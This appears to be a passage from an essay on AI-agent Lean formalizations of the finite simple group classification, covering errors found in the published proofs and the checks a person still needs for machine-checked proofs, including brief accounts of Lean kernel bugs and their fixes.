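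The human project had the same problem with the quasithin groups. Aschbacher's 1992 typescript in effect assumed that Mason's part was correct, but the statement of the classification didn't include this assumption. In Lean, the assumption would have appeared as a hypothesis in the quasithin theorem and in every theorem that used that theorem, including the classification, until somebody proved it.

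The omitted covers of M₂₂ would also have shown up. A Lean proof that divides a problem into cases has to show that the cases cover every possibility and then prove each one. With two covers missing, one of those proofs would have failed. Nobody would have needed to remember Mazet's correction, because the agents would have had to prove whatever value of the Schur multiplier they used.

### When checking could not keep up

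As the codebase grew, the agents wrote proofs faster than Lean could recheck them. A change to a basic theorem can force Lean to recheck everything that depends on it, and dozens of agents were making changes at the same time.

A full rebuild of FormaTheoria's code took more than half an hour on a single server. If build time grows in proportion to the number of lines, Axiom's final code would take most of a day on the same machine. Axiom's engineers had to rework part of their infrastructure during the project. They ran more checks in parallel and added a shared cache so that an agent could reuse results that Lean had already checked for another agent.

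The group theorists had a similar backlog of preprints in the late 1970s, but no comparable way to clear it. Checking a preprint took a specialist months, and most of the few specialists were busy writing preprints of their own. Axiom could clear its backlog by spending money on engineering and more computers, without having to train people for decades.

Lean also checks the ten-thousandth file as thoroughly as the first, whereas human checkers had become less careful towards the end. A backlog of unchecked files delays the result, but it gives nobody a reason to skip any of them.

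### A day with one milestone

On October 13, dozens of agents wrote code all day, but the team completed only one milestone. The plan had 108 milestones to complete in 24 days, an average of 4.5 a day.

The remaining tasks were too large. Each contained many unsolved problems, and although the agents kept producing new proofs, it was hard to tell how many of them the final result needed. So Axiom split the tasks into smaller, more precise ones and required agents to explain how the small proofs would combine to give the original result.

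Progress was also hard to measure in Gorenstein's project, especially in the quasithin case. Nobody seems to have asked Mason for an outline showing how the sections of his manuscript would together prove the theorem. Such an outline might well have exposed the missing subcases before 1989.

Keeping track of the pieces has been a problem for other AI projects too. DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026) describes the platform behind the formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, in which Claude, Anthropic's AI model, proved 29,500 intermediate theorems in 11 days. Early attempts without the platform failed because agents lost track of dependencies and duplicated each other's work. Prove2Me splits a theorem into small tasks and maintains a graph of how the results depend on each other. To avoid duplication, FormaTheoria records which results its agents are working on, and an agent that needs one of them waits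 for it instead of starting again.

These records matter partly because a language model can only take in a limited amount of text at once, so on a long task FormaTheoria repeatedly replaces the older part of an agent's history with a summary. The longest run lasted more than nine days and needed 606 summaries. The agent loses whatever a summary leaves out unless it is also in the files, so the system stores the graph of lemmas separately and puts it back into the agent's context each time.

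*The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*, which Axiom published in November 2026, contrasts the company's code for the classification, organized around a single theorem, with its formalization of a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry, designed for reuse. Someone citing the classification only needs the main theorem to be stated correctly, but anyone reusing one of the roughly two million other declarations has more to check, because a lemma may have an awkward extra hypothesis that didn't matter in the one place where the proof needed it.

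## What the proof checker found in the published papers

Before 2026, nobody had checked every step of the classification to a single standard. The formalizations did, so the defects they exposed are the best evidence of what authors, referees, seminar participants and rewriters had missed.

### How many defects, and who counted them

Axiom reported that most of the problems were minor, such as typos, errors in tables and dropped hypotheses. It also counted 34 "noteworthy deviations from the published record", which its team had to resolve. It promised a long list of errata, prepared with some of the group theorists whose work the classification rests on. Huxiu (虎嗅) reports that hundreds of anomalies were recorded in total.

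Press accounts differ on how serious the 34 deviations are. 虎嗅 calls them all major logical deviations. Самойлова (2026), in the Russian outlet N+1's news report *ИИ-агенты Axiom Math формализовали доказательство самой длинной теоремы в истории математики*, calls them substantial discrepancies and adds that some were statements with counterexamples. According to 机器之心, they include slips, missing conditions and problems that needed a new derivation. This description fits Axiom's word "noteworthy" best. A deviation is a place where the Lean proof had to depart from the printed one, so the figure doesn't mean that 34 lemmas were false.

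FormaTheoria's count is much smaller and covers much less material. Nie and colleagues describe four defects and two mismatches between sources in 1,037 pages of books and papers. The system repaired most problems itself and recorded them only in its logs. The researchers searched these logs afterwards and warn that they may have missed some problems. Their count is complete only for the two problems that the agents had to pass to a person.

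Both counts are probably too low, because Lean checks the proof that the agents wrote, which may differ from the published one. If an agent finds its own proof of a lemma, a mistake in the published proof can go unnoticed. For example, FormaTheoria used an older theorem of Glauberman in place of an appendix on Puig's subgroup, so it would not have found an error in that appendix.

### Slips and missing hypotheses

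One slip is in the odd order proof's definition of a type I subgroup M, which also involves a normal subgroup H of M. Part of the definition requires that, for some prime p, O_p′(M) is cyclic, where O_p′(M) is the largest normal subgroup of M whose number of elements is not divisible by p. It should require O_p′(H) to be cyclic instead.

Since H is normal in M, O_p′(H) lies inside O_p′(M). The printed condition is therefore at least as hard to satisfy as the intended one, and a subgroup that should count as type I may fail it. FormaTheoria's prover repeatedly failed to prove a proposition in Bender and Glauberman's book from the printed definition. It eventually stopped and passed the problem to a person, who worked out the intended condition from the book's proof.

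Peterfalvi's book has the same wrong letter in its version of the definition. The error probably passed from one book to the other, or into both from a common source. Comparing the two definitions would therefore not have revealed it. Nie and colleagues think Gonthier's team may have run into the same problem during the earlier formalization in Rocq.

A person had to settle this because Lean can't determine why a proof attempt failed. The prover may be too weak, the translation may be wrong, a prerequisite may be missing, or the book may contain a mistake.

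The missing hypothesis was easier to fix. A lemma about a group Q₁, in an appendix to Peterfalvi's book, is true only if Q₁ has an odd number of elements, but the lemma doesn't state this condition. Peterfalvi proves that the number is odd before he applies the lemma. FormaTheoria's reconciler found the omission and added the condition.

A third defect, a false theorem, is described below. The fourth was a slip in a 1963 paper by Graham Higman, where a list of basis elements ran one index too far. The prover corrected it without help.

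Neither mismatch was a mistake. One was between the two definitions of type I described in the previous section. The other concerned Suzuki 2-groups, a family of groups whose size is a power of 2. Peterfalvi's definition requires a cyclic group K in which exactly one member carries any given involution to any other, while Higman's requires at least one. Peterfalvi's condition obviously implies Higman's, and the proof needed only that direction. The two definitions are equivalent, but Higman needed a further, difficult theorem to prove the converse.

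### Two false statements

Bertram Huppert's textbook *Endliche Gruppen I* contains a false version of Dickson's theorem, which lists all the subgroups of PSL(2, q), where q = p^f is a power of a prime p. Some of these subgroups have p^m × t members. They combine a commutative group of p^m members, all of order p except the identity, with a cyclic group of t members. The theorem says which values of t are possible:

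- printed version: t divides (p^m − 1)/d and t divides p^f − 1
- correct version: t divides p^m − 1 and t divides (p^f − 1)/d

The number d is 2 if q is odd and 1 if q is even, so the mistake matters only when q is odd. FormaTheoria's prover found counterexamples, and a person then worked out the correct statement.

A counterexample to the printed version, with q = 9, is small enough to check by hand. PSL(2, 9) is isomorphic to A₆, the group of even rearrangements of six symbols. The rearrangement that cycles 1, 2 and 3 and the one that swaps 1 with 2 and 4 with 5 together generate a subgroup with six members, so p^m = 3 and t = 2. The printed version would require 2 to divide (3 − 1)/2 = 1, which is false. Under the correct version, 2 must divide both 3 − 1 = 2 and (9 − 1)/2 = 4, and it does.

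Mistakes like this are dangerous because people use such lists to divide a proof into cases. Anyone who relied on the printed list could have missed a case without making an error of their own. The proofs of FormaTheoria's later theorems worked with the corrected list.

The second false statement affected the classification itself. It is a lemma equating two quantities, from Aschbacher and Smith's volumes on the quasithin case. 机器之心 reports that Axiom's agents refuted it with SL(2, 5), the cover of A₅ with 120 elements. For this group, one of the quantities is 1, but it would have to be 2 for the lemma to hold.

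Replacing the equality with an inequality makes the lemma true, but a later argument relied on the equality and no longer covers groups for which the two quantities differ. The team therefore extended an earlier part of the proof to handle those groups. Repairing the lemma led to changes in two other places, but the quasithin theorem stayed the same.

This lemma apparently left a gap in the quasithin case for 22 years after Aschbacher and Smith published their volumes, since that case has no second proof. The group that exposed the gap is the smallest cover of any simple group.

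### What the Unbalanced Group Theorem does

The largest problem Axiom found was in a proof about the unwanted odd-order subgroups in centralizers of involutions. Let O(G) be the largest normal subgroup of G with an odd number of elements, and let C_G(t) be the centralizer of t in G. Cook calls G unbalanced if it has an involution t for which O(C_G(t)) is not contained in O(G).

If G is simple and its members do not all commute, then O(G) contains only the identity. So G is unbalanced if the centralizer of at least one involution has a normal subgroup of odd size greater than 1. In A₇, for example, the centralizer of the involution that swaps 1 with 2 and 3 with 4 contains the three rotations of the remaining symbols 5, 6 and 7, which form a normal subgroup. In A₈, which is balanced, the same involution fixes four symbols, and the group of rearrangements of four symbols has no normal subgroup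 of odd size greater than 1.

The theorem says which groups can be unbalanced. Gilman and Solomon (1979), in *Finite Groups with Small Unbalancing 2-Components*, state it as a conjecture. According to them, every unbalanced group has a piece on which the odd subgroup acts nontrivially, and ignoring central members and odd normal subgroups in that piece leaves one of these simple groups:

- a group of Lie type over a number system of odd size;
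- an alternating group on an odd number of symbols;
- PSL(3, 4) or Held's sporadic group.

If G is simple, that piece is G itself. An unbalanced simple group must therefore already be on the classification's list, so a smallest missing group can't be unbalanced. This means the centralizers of its involutions have no unwanted odd subgroups, which is what the signalizer method was designed to show.

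Thompson conjectured a weaker form of the theorem in 1973, and conversations among Aschbacher, Goldschmidt, Thompson and John Walter the next year drew attention to the stronger form. The stronger form was easier to attack because a proof by induction can assume it for smaller groups, which is more useful than assuming the weaker form. By 1979 Gilman and Solomon, building on papers by Aschbacher, Foote, Harris, Griess and others, could show that the whole conjecture would follow from solving the standard component problem for seven particular groups.

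### Walter's mistake

Axiom began with Walter's 1986 proof. In one key step, Walter takes a group from a certain family, lets an involution act on it, and looks at the simple piece of the centralizer. He assumed that this piece always belongs to the same family, which would make the family closed under this operation, just as the even numbers are closed under addition.

PSL(2, 49) shows that Walter's family isn't closed. The 49 elements of its number system have the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers modulo 7 and i² = −1. The map that sends a + bi to a − bi respects addition and multiplication, and applying it twice gives back the original element. Applying it to every entry of a matrix therefore gives an involution that acts on PSL(2, 49). This involution fixes the matrices whose entries are whole numbers modulo 7, and these form PSL(2, 7), the simple piece that Walter has to consider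 in his argument.

PSL(2, 49) is in Walter's family, but PSL(2, 7) is not. According to 虎嗅, this is because 7 is a Mersenne prime, a prime that is one less than a power of 2. The centralizer of an involution in PSL(2, 7) has 7 + 1 = 8 members, so its only subgroup of odd order is the trivial one. In PSL(2, 49), the centralizer has 48 members and contains a normal subgroup with three members. If Walter's family excludes every Mersenne prime for the same reason, the next one, 31, gives another counterexample, with PSL(2, 961) leading to PSL(2, 31).

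The proof was in effect missing a case, because Walter had no reason to treat PSL(2, 7) if he thought it could never come up.

The information needed to notice this was already in print. One of the theorems that Gilman and Solomon quote, due to Foote and Harris, lists the groups in which a piece PSL(2, q) can appear in this way. The first entry is PSL(2, q²), with exactly this kind of involution. A reader of Walter's paper would have had to set q = 7 and remember that the family left out PSL(2, 7). This is easier to see forty years later, but it suggests a quick test for reviewers of long proofs. They can check any lemma about a family being closed, or two quantities always being equal, on the smallest groups and on the groups that the definitions exclude. Such a test could have found either counterexample, SL(2, 5) or PSL(2, 49).

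### Lyons, Solomon and a new theorem

Axiom's project followed the first-generation proof. 虎嗅 reports that switching to a later proof from the second-generation programme would have meant formalizing a huge number of additional results. The team instead consulted Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon.

The idea for another route came from Solomon's 1976 work on maximal 2-components. A 2-component is like a component, except that it may also involve an odd normal subgroup. Suppose a and b are commuting involutions, and J is a 2-component of the centralizer of a. If b acts trivially on J, apart from J's odd normal subgroup, then J corresponds to a 2-component K of the centralizer of b, and K may be larger than J. The same step can lead from K to a third involution, and so on. J is maximal if these steps never change its simple top, the simple group that remains when central members and odd normal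 subgroups are ignored.

The agents then proved a new result, "Preservation of simple tops", which gives conditions under which the simple top stays the same when certain subgroups are compared. This removes the need for Walter's assumption that every piece stays inside one family. According to Axiom Math, the new argument instead keeps track of how the individual pieces are related.

The result is Theorem 2.3 in the 35-page paper *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*. Combined with known results, it gives the version of the theorem for simple groups, which the classification needs. Human mathematicians worked out the approach using Solomon's theory, and AxiomProver proved the new theorem and formalized the proof.

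After finishing the formalization, Axiom's mathematicians found a shorter repair that uses only first-generation methods and does not need the new theorem. They kept the theorem because it is a result in its own right. So repairing the proof had not required any new group theory, and the specialists of the 1980s could probably have done it themselves if somebody had pointed out the mistake.

### The classification was not in danger

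Axiom Math states that the mistake does not affect the classification and that other proofs of the Unbalanced Group Theorem remain valid. 虎嗅 (Huxiu) wrongly told its readers that the 15,000-page proof could have collapsed at any moment. The mistake was a practical problem for Axiom, because the proof it had chosen to translate did not work.

机器之心's headline about a flaw from 40 years ago accurately describes Walter's paper. The classification did lack a complete proof for much of that time, but for reasons other than Walter's flaw, mainly the quasithin case.

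The press focused mostly on Walter's mistake, perhaps because the repair produced a new theorem. The lemma to which SL(2, 5) is a counterexample was arguably a bigger problem, because there was no second proof. Even that error threatened only the argument, and the audit gave no reason to think that a simple group was missing from the classification.

### What this says about local repair

Aschbacher argued that the classification could be trusted because its errors need only local repairs, and the audit is the strongest support this view has had. People had found the earlier errors by chance, often in parts of the proof they already distrusted, whereas the agents had to work through every case. Axiom's team repaired or avoided any problems the agents found within 24 days, and the list of simple groups did not change.

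The repairs ranged from one letter in a definition to a new proof of a major theorem. All were local in the sense that later results could keep their statements, but "local" understates the work involved. The largest repair needed advice from Lyons and Solomon, two of the few people who still knew the original arguments well. Both are now in their late seventies or early eighties. AI systems may eventually make up for some of this expertise when it is lost, but this case doesn't test whether they can, because both men were available to help.

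The audit also provides little evidence about sources that the agents did not need and so had no reason to check. These include alternative proofs, abandoned approaches and results that turned out to be unnecessary. They may have more serious errors, because people had less reason to reread them.

A local repair to a proof can also change the theorem's statement. Thompson had overlooked the Tits group, and by his account the only change his earlier papers needed was to add it to the list in his main theorem. The same kind of repair to the full classification would add a new simple group, and mathematicians would then have to recheck every proof that works through the list.

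Completed formalizations are also a biased sample of long proofs. People attempt an enormous formalization only when they already believe the theorem, and they finish it only if they can repair every error along the way. If a proof contains a fatal error, the attempt either stops or ends in a refutation. Completed formalizations will therefore show that errors are repairable, however common fatal errors are in other long proofs.

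Some errors in serious mathematics invalidate the result as stated. According to 虎嗅, Vladimir Voevodsky, who won a Fields Medal in 2002, found while lecturing in 1999–2000 that a key lemma in his own earlier work was wrong and that he could not save it in its original form. In 2013 he confirmed that another of his results, from 1989, was false. Someone had proposed a counterexample in 1998.

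## What a person must still check in a machine-checked proof

Lean's kernel has confirmed that Axiom's code proves its formal statement. People still have to decide whether that statement is the classification theorem, and whether they can rely on the kernel. In November 2026, on the Xena blog, Kevin Buzzard listed four questions to ask about any body of Lean code, especially if AI wrote it. He noted that for many of the results OpenAI had released the month before, nobody had answered all four yet, though he had no reason to expect any of those results to fail.

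The table applies the four questions to the classification.

| Question | What to do | Rough cost | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Does the headline statement say the theorem? | Read the statement and the definitions it uses | Days to weeks of expert reading | Often only when a reader notices |
| 2. Does the code compile? | Build it in a sandbox | A large server, probably for most of a day | An error, or the machine runs out of memory |
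| 3. Does the code prove that statement without extra assumptions? | Print the axioms and the full statement | Little, once the code is built | An unexpected axiom or condition |
| 4. Does the code exploit a bug in the kernel? | Recheck the proof with other kernels | Computing time, if the tools can handle the size | Another kernel rejects the proof |

### Reading the headline statement

Buzzard's version of Fermat's Last Theorem is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A mathematician who knows Lean would spot the mistake quickly, and requiring the numbers to be positive fixes it. Guu (2026) points out in *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized* that Fermat's theorem can be stated using only positive integers, addition, equality and exponentiation.

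The classification is much harder to read. Its formal statement takes five lines, but its file imports more than 900 others, with over 250,000 lines in total. Buzzard estimates that about 5,600 of those lines matter, or roughly one in 7,700 lines of Axiom's code, because they define the terms in the statement, including the sporadic groups. At 50 lines an hour, which may be optimistic for a construction of the Monster, one reader would need almost three working weeks. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups carefully.

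Long statements are not unusual in Lean, because Mathlib still lacks many definitions. Buzzard mentions a Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in algebraic geometry, that needs over 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib.

A reader also has to know Lean's conventions. For example, Höhn notes that Mathlib's function for counting a group's members gives 0 for an infinite group. Since 0 is even, a theorem about groups with "an even number of members" would also cover every infinite group unless it separately required the group to be finite.

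### What the existence of a proof tells us

Buzzard thinks Axiom's proof of its formal statement is by far the strongest evidence that the statement is correct. How strong that evidence is depends on the kind of mistake. The theorem has the form "if G is a finite simple group, then G is on the list", and if a wrong definition makes this false, it can't be proved.

If a wrong matrix entry makes the definition of M₂₂ describe some other group, the list no longer includes the real M₂₂, which is still a finite simple group. The classification statement is then false, and a sound kernel will reject every attempted proof. The same happens if the definition of "simple" is too broad. If it included the group with one element, for example, that group would be a counterexample.

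This is enough to check nearly everything about the sporadic groups. If each of the 26 definitions describes a single group, and the definitions of the infinite families don't let in any sporadic group, then the 26 definitions have to cover all 26 sporadic groups, so each must describe a different one. The names could still be attached to the wrong groups. If somebody had swapped the definitions of the Monster and the Baby Monster, the list would contain the same groups and the proof would still pass.

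A proof checker also accepts mistaken definitions that make the theorem too easy to prove. If "sporadic" meant any finite simple group outside the other families, the classification would be trivial. An error would be harder to notice if the definition of a family of Lie type allowed one parameter value too many. The Tits group, which Thompson once overlooked, arises at the smallest parameter value of one such family, where the group isn't simple but a subgroup of it is. If a loose definition included an extra group like this, the formal theorem could be true even though the printed list was missing a group.

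The definition of "simple" could also be too narrow. In Guu's toy example, a library defines "IsPrime" to mean a prime greater than 3. A proof that every such number leaves remainder 1 or 5 when divided by 6 would be correct, but a reader who assumes the usual meaning of "prime" would think the theorem also covers 2 and 3. If "simple group" had an extra condition like this, Axiom's theorem would cover fewer groups than it appears to. The risk is small if the statement uses Mathlib's definition, which many experts have read and used.

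A reader mainly needs to confirm that "finite simple group" has its usual meaning, that each sporadic definition constructs one particular group, and that each family has the right parameters. This is much less work than checking every matrix, and may take days rather than weeks. To cite a fact about the Monster, a reader also has to know which definition describes it.

### Comparing definitions built separately

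A group's size is a good test of its definition. Höhn explains that, if the classification is true, a finite simple group's size identifies it up to isomorphism, with two kinds of exception. A₈ and PSL(3, 4) both have 20,160 elements, and two families of Lie type, B_r(q) and C_r(q), have equal sizes when r is at least 3 and q is odd. None of these groups is sporadic. So a Lean proof that one of Axiom's definitions of a sporadic group gives a simple group of the published size would establish which group it defines.

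Höhn proved both facts for separate constructions of fifteen sporadic groups, from M₁₁ to the largest Fischer group. He also describes another public repository with certificates of size and simplicity for fourteen sporadic groups, including two he didn't cover, Janko's first group and Held's group. Together the two projects cover 17 of the 26 sporadic groups. A Lean proof that Axiom's M₂₄ is isomorphic to Höhn's would make it very unlikely that either definition is wrong, because both would have to contain the same mistake. Höhn's paper, which came out a month before Axiom's release, doesn't make this comparison.

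The Monster, which isn't among the 17, has been tested differently. *Vertex Operator Algebras in Lean* (2026) proves that Axiom's Monster is isomorphic to the symmetry group of the moonshine module, an infinite-dimensional algebraic structure whose symmetry group is known to be the Monster. The proof uses Axiom's library unmodified. It relies on Axiom's theorem that the group generated by certain matrices is the full symmetry group of an algebra.

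Guu also linked the two libraries. They used different coordinates and bases for the Monster's 196,884-dimensional algebra, so Guu had to prove that their versions were the same. Guu is still cautious about the result because a reader now has to check the definition of the moonshine module too. That is a fair objection, but an error in the definition of the Monster would go unnoticed only if there were a matching mistake in a library that other people built for another purpose.

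These projects leave eight sporadic groups without a second Lean construction or a similar test: Janko's third and fourth groups, the Baby Monster, and the groups of Rudvalis, O'Nan, Harada–Norton, Lyons and Thompson. A reader with limited time could start with the definitions of these groups.

### How often translations go wrong

Nie and colleagues ran a pilot with ten definitions and theorems from the literature. FormaTheoria's translator got six right without a review. It got nine right when a reviewer explained its errors, and all ten with a review rubric that the system itself had improved.

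Review seems to help, but ten items are too few to show that the remaining error rate is low. If reviewed translations were wrong 26% of the time, there would still be about a 5% chance that all ten were correct. The reviewer is also a language model, so it may misread a source in the same way as the translator.

Some formalizations do not even state the main theorem of the accompanying paper. Buzzard counted around 38 of these among OpenAI's 290, or 13%. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in commutative algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI never said that the code covered the main result, but someone who saw only that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that it did.

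The other 252 or so formalizations state something that looks like the main theorem, but a person must still check their definitions. Four days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer wrote in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* applies Buzzard's questions to a smaller collection, the 26 Lean files behind a website that AI agents write. Six kernels accepted all 26 files, but the agents still had to correct thirteen sentences on the site that claimed more than the files proved. In most of the problems still on their list, a file proved something exact about its own definition, while the web page discussed the real thing that the definition was meant to represent.

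A correct formal statement doesn't guarantee that the written proof is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, doesn't correspond to the written proof that OpenAI published with it. This matters to anyone who wants to learn from the written proof or reuse its lemmas, but someone who only needs the theorem can rely on the Lean proof, as long as its statement is right.

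Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is in general harder than the halting problem, which no computer program can solve. This is a worst-case result, so it gives no error rate for ordinary papers. But it means that no program can certify every translation, so people will still have to read the statements.

### Compiling the code

A reviewer should build the code on a machine they control, preferably in a sandbox, because Lean is also a programming language and a Lean file can delete other files. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory. He told the company he couldn't make any claims about the proof until he saw it compile. Anthropic then lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the build worked.

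The classification has more than three times as many lines, so few mathematicians could build it on their own computers. A reviewer who borrows a machine from the company that wrote the proof also has to trust that machine. Renting one elsewhere avoids this and probably costs little compared with three weeks of an expert's time.

A correct proof can fail to build, because the code may need a particular version of Lean. Two of Artificial Wasteland's 26 files no longer compiled under Lean 4.36.0 because newer releases had changed how certain commands behave, and the agents repaired both without changing the theorems. Höhn's first attempt at a final build also stopped partway through, but he then built the affected part separately and repeated the whole run successfully. He published the commands he used and the exact versions of Lean, Mathlib and his own code, which another person needs to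 repeat the check.

### Axioms, placeholders and hidden assumptions

Once the code compiles, the Lean command "#print axioms" lists every axiom a theorem depends on, including those used by its lemmas. Lean's three standard axioms should cause no concern. One treats two statements as equal if each implies the other, the second is a form of the axiom of choice, and the third makes related objects equal in a quotient. *The Herzog–Schönheim Conjecture for Solvable Groups* (2026) reports exactly these three for its main theorem. If a proof contains the placeholder "sorry", the list includes an extra axiom for it.

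Other extra axioms may be legitimate, but they give the reviewer more to check. The Lean proof in *Resolvent Components of Completely Normal Elements and the Morgan-Mullen Conjecture* (2026) takes two published theorems as axioms and relies on 25 checking programs that run outside the kernel. The paper discloses all of this. A reviewer has to compare both theorems with their sources, as for the headline statement, and also has to believe that the theorems are true. In the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025), Jason Rute estimates that every axiom makes a proof "twice as hard to trust".

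Bugs in programs that run outside the kernel can make Lean accept a bogus proof. Ilunga (2026), in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, did this with a very short proof that used a bug in one of Lean's text-handling functions. The function went wrong when asked for a piece of text at an extremely large position. The kernel was not at fault, and Lean's developers fixed the function in version 4.34. But any proof that relies on compiled code still depends on that code being correct, so the reviewer should check whether the list of axioms includes one for compiled evaluation.

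The list of axioms doesn't include hypotheses, because they belong to the theorem's statement. A Lean file can declare variables and assumptions once for the theorems below, rather like the standing conventions in Peterfalvi's book. Rute warns that such declarations can contradict one another. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a theorem under contradictory assumptions is worthless, even though the kernel accepts it and the axioms look normal. Reviewers should therefore print the complete statement instead of reading only the lines next to the theorem's name.

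*What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, by Sonny, tests these checks on seven tiny files, six of them deliberately flawed. Five appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5 and one calls 1 a prime number, yet Lean builds all seven without an error. Sonny caught two of the flawed files by checking their axioms. A third had skipped the kernel during the build, and Sonny caught it by running a kernel on the finished proof. The other three used misleading definitions and could be caught only by reading those definitions.

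### A bug in the kernel

A kernel can fail because its logic is inconsistent or because its code has a bug. An inconsistency is very unlikely. Hales cites a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner, who translated standard set theory into a logic like Lean's, and translated a version of that logic back into set theory with extra axioms about very large infinite sets. A contradiction in the logic would therefore also be a contradiction in the extended set theory.

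Programming mistakes do happen. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd.

*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (De Moura, 2026) traces the bug to the way Lean's kernel checks users' definitions of new kinds of data. For some definitions nested inside others, the kernel first built an auxiliary definition that left out certain parameters, so it never checked them. Someone could put an invalid expression in one of those parameters and use it to prove a contradiction. Lean's normal input system would have caught the expression, so an attacker had to use special code to send the definition straight to the kernel. Three days after Kumar's post, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the exploit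 to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it, and Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour.

The standard safeguard is to recheck a proof with a kernel that other people wrote. Kumar's proof had also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent Lean kernel written in Rust. That version had a different bug, which nanoda's developer had already fixed, and the proof exploited both bugs. Kumar thinks this was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

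Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, questions whether storing complete proofs for an independent checker is worth the large amount of memory it uses. He knew of no case in which such a checker had caught an error that got past a kernel. Paulson develops a rival proof assistant, Isabelle, which does not store complete proofs.

Two days later, de Moura reported more programming mistakes in Lean's kernel, all of which nanoda caught. An OpenAI researcher had found them with an AI system specialized in cybersecurity. They came from a deliberate search, so Paulson's observation about proofs in actual use may still hold, but they do show that the two kernels often fail in different places. The Collatz case mainly shows that a reviewer needs the current version of each kernel.

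### Rechecking with several kernels

In October, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) announced a command that rechecks a project with Lean's own kernel and four others. Under close supervision by the Lean developer Joachim Breitner, Claude wrote one of the four, con-leche, and a proof that it is consistent. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so con-leche can't accept a contradiction unless set theory contains one.

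That guarantee still depends on Lean's official kernel, which checked the consistency proof, and on the compiler and other software that runs con-leche, where a bug could still produce a wrong answer. Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and proved that the translation follows the same checking algorithm. An error would now have to get past two different compilers. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Breitner describes how mathematicians used con-leche in November to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

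Breitner has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless somebody asked it to. Bugs that need special code to reach the kernel are also unlikely to be exploited by accident. Axiom's library uses a release candidate of Lean 4.35, which came after the fixes for both the Collatz bug and the one Ilunga described.

Rechecking the classification would still be worthwhile, but its size makes that difficult. Con-leche can check all of Mathlib, about 2.5 million lines, in around 100 seconds. At the same speed per line, it would need about half an hour for Axiom's code. But Lean first has to export the whole proof to a file. Höhn's export of 70,891 declarations for nanoda took 936 megabytes. Axiom's project has about 2.05 million declarations, so its file might be around 27 gigabytes, and a checker may need several times that much memory. Eleven days before Axiom's release, de Moura wrote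 that the current approach does not scale to the largest projects. He proposed more compact files and checkers that work through a proof in stages.

### Fixing the statement first

The check is safer if somebody writes the formal statement before seeing the proof and keeps it in a file that the prover can't change. A tool called Comparator then builds the submitted code in a sandbox, exports the proof, runs a kernel on it outside the sandbox, and checks that the proved statement matches the one in the file. Lean's language reference recommends Comparator for situations where someone might cheat, such as competitions with high rewards. SafeVerify, a Lean package listed on Reservoir, does a similar comparison and also rejects any axioms beyond the standard three.

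These tools prevent a prover from quietly changing the theorem, but a person still has to get the original statement right. Höhn ran Comparator on 911 definitions and theorems, and all passed. He points out that the reference file used the same definitions as the proofs, so the test could not reveal a wrong definition.

*Kaplansky's conjectures fail for torsion-free hyperbolic groups in positive characteristic* (2026) puts all its definitions and statements in one short file, which the AI agents were not allowed to edit. Some of the definitions are copied from OpenAI's published ones, so any mistake in those would carry over.

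For the classification, the best check of this kind would be for group theorists to write their own definitions of the families and the 26 sporadic groups without looking at Axiom's definitions. Someone would then have to prove in Lean that the two sets of definitions agree. Höhn's constructions could be used for a good part of this work.

*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* offers a bet that a flawed AI-written proof will get through these checks within a year. The bet is won if such a proof passes Comparator and then survives at least 48 hours of discussion that includes two experienced Lean programmers. Either a subtle mistake in the statement or a bug in Lean would count as a flaw.

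### Keeping an audit up to date

An audit covers only one version of the code. If someone later changes a definition, every theorem that uses it may still compile, but with a slightly different meaning. Guu calls the result of building on definitions that nobody has checked "semantic debt", and thinks the community will have to rely on maintainers who understand the mathematics and review each change.

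This already matters in practice for the classification. Guu and *Vertex Operator Algebras in Lean* both link moonshine to Axiom's Monster, but they use different snapshots of Axiom's code. Whoever reads the 5,600 lines of definitions should record which snapshot they read, so the next reader only has to check what has changed.

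## Estimating how many errors remain in a long proof

Most long proofs have no machine-checked version, but a reviewer can still use simple arithmetic to estimate how many errors remain. Each estimate depends on assumptions that are often false for long proofs.

### Errors per page

The 34 noteworthy deviations that Axiom counted come to about one for every 440 of the classification's 15,000 pages. At the same rate, a work of 1,221 pages, the length of Aschbacher and Smith's quasithin volumes, should have

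1,221 × 34/15,000 ≈ 2.8

noteworthy defects. The chance that it has none is the chance that all 1,221 pages are free of them:

(1 − 34/15,000)¹²²¹ ≈ 0.06, or 6%.

This estimate assumes that every page is equally likely to have a defect, whatever is on the other pages. In practice, defects probably cluster in difficult or hurried work. Suppose that half of all works this long have twice the average rate of defects and the other half have none. The average is still 2.8 defects per work, but the chance that a given work has none rises from 6% to just over 50%.

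The rate is also rough. If the proof has 10,000 pages, the lowest of the usual estimates, the expected number of defects rises to 4.2 and the chance of none falls below 2%. The result also depends on what counts as a defect. The four defects that Nie and colleagues described work out to about one per 260 pages, but two of them were slips that Axiom might have called minor.

### Error rates in published mathematics

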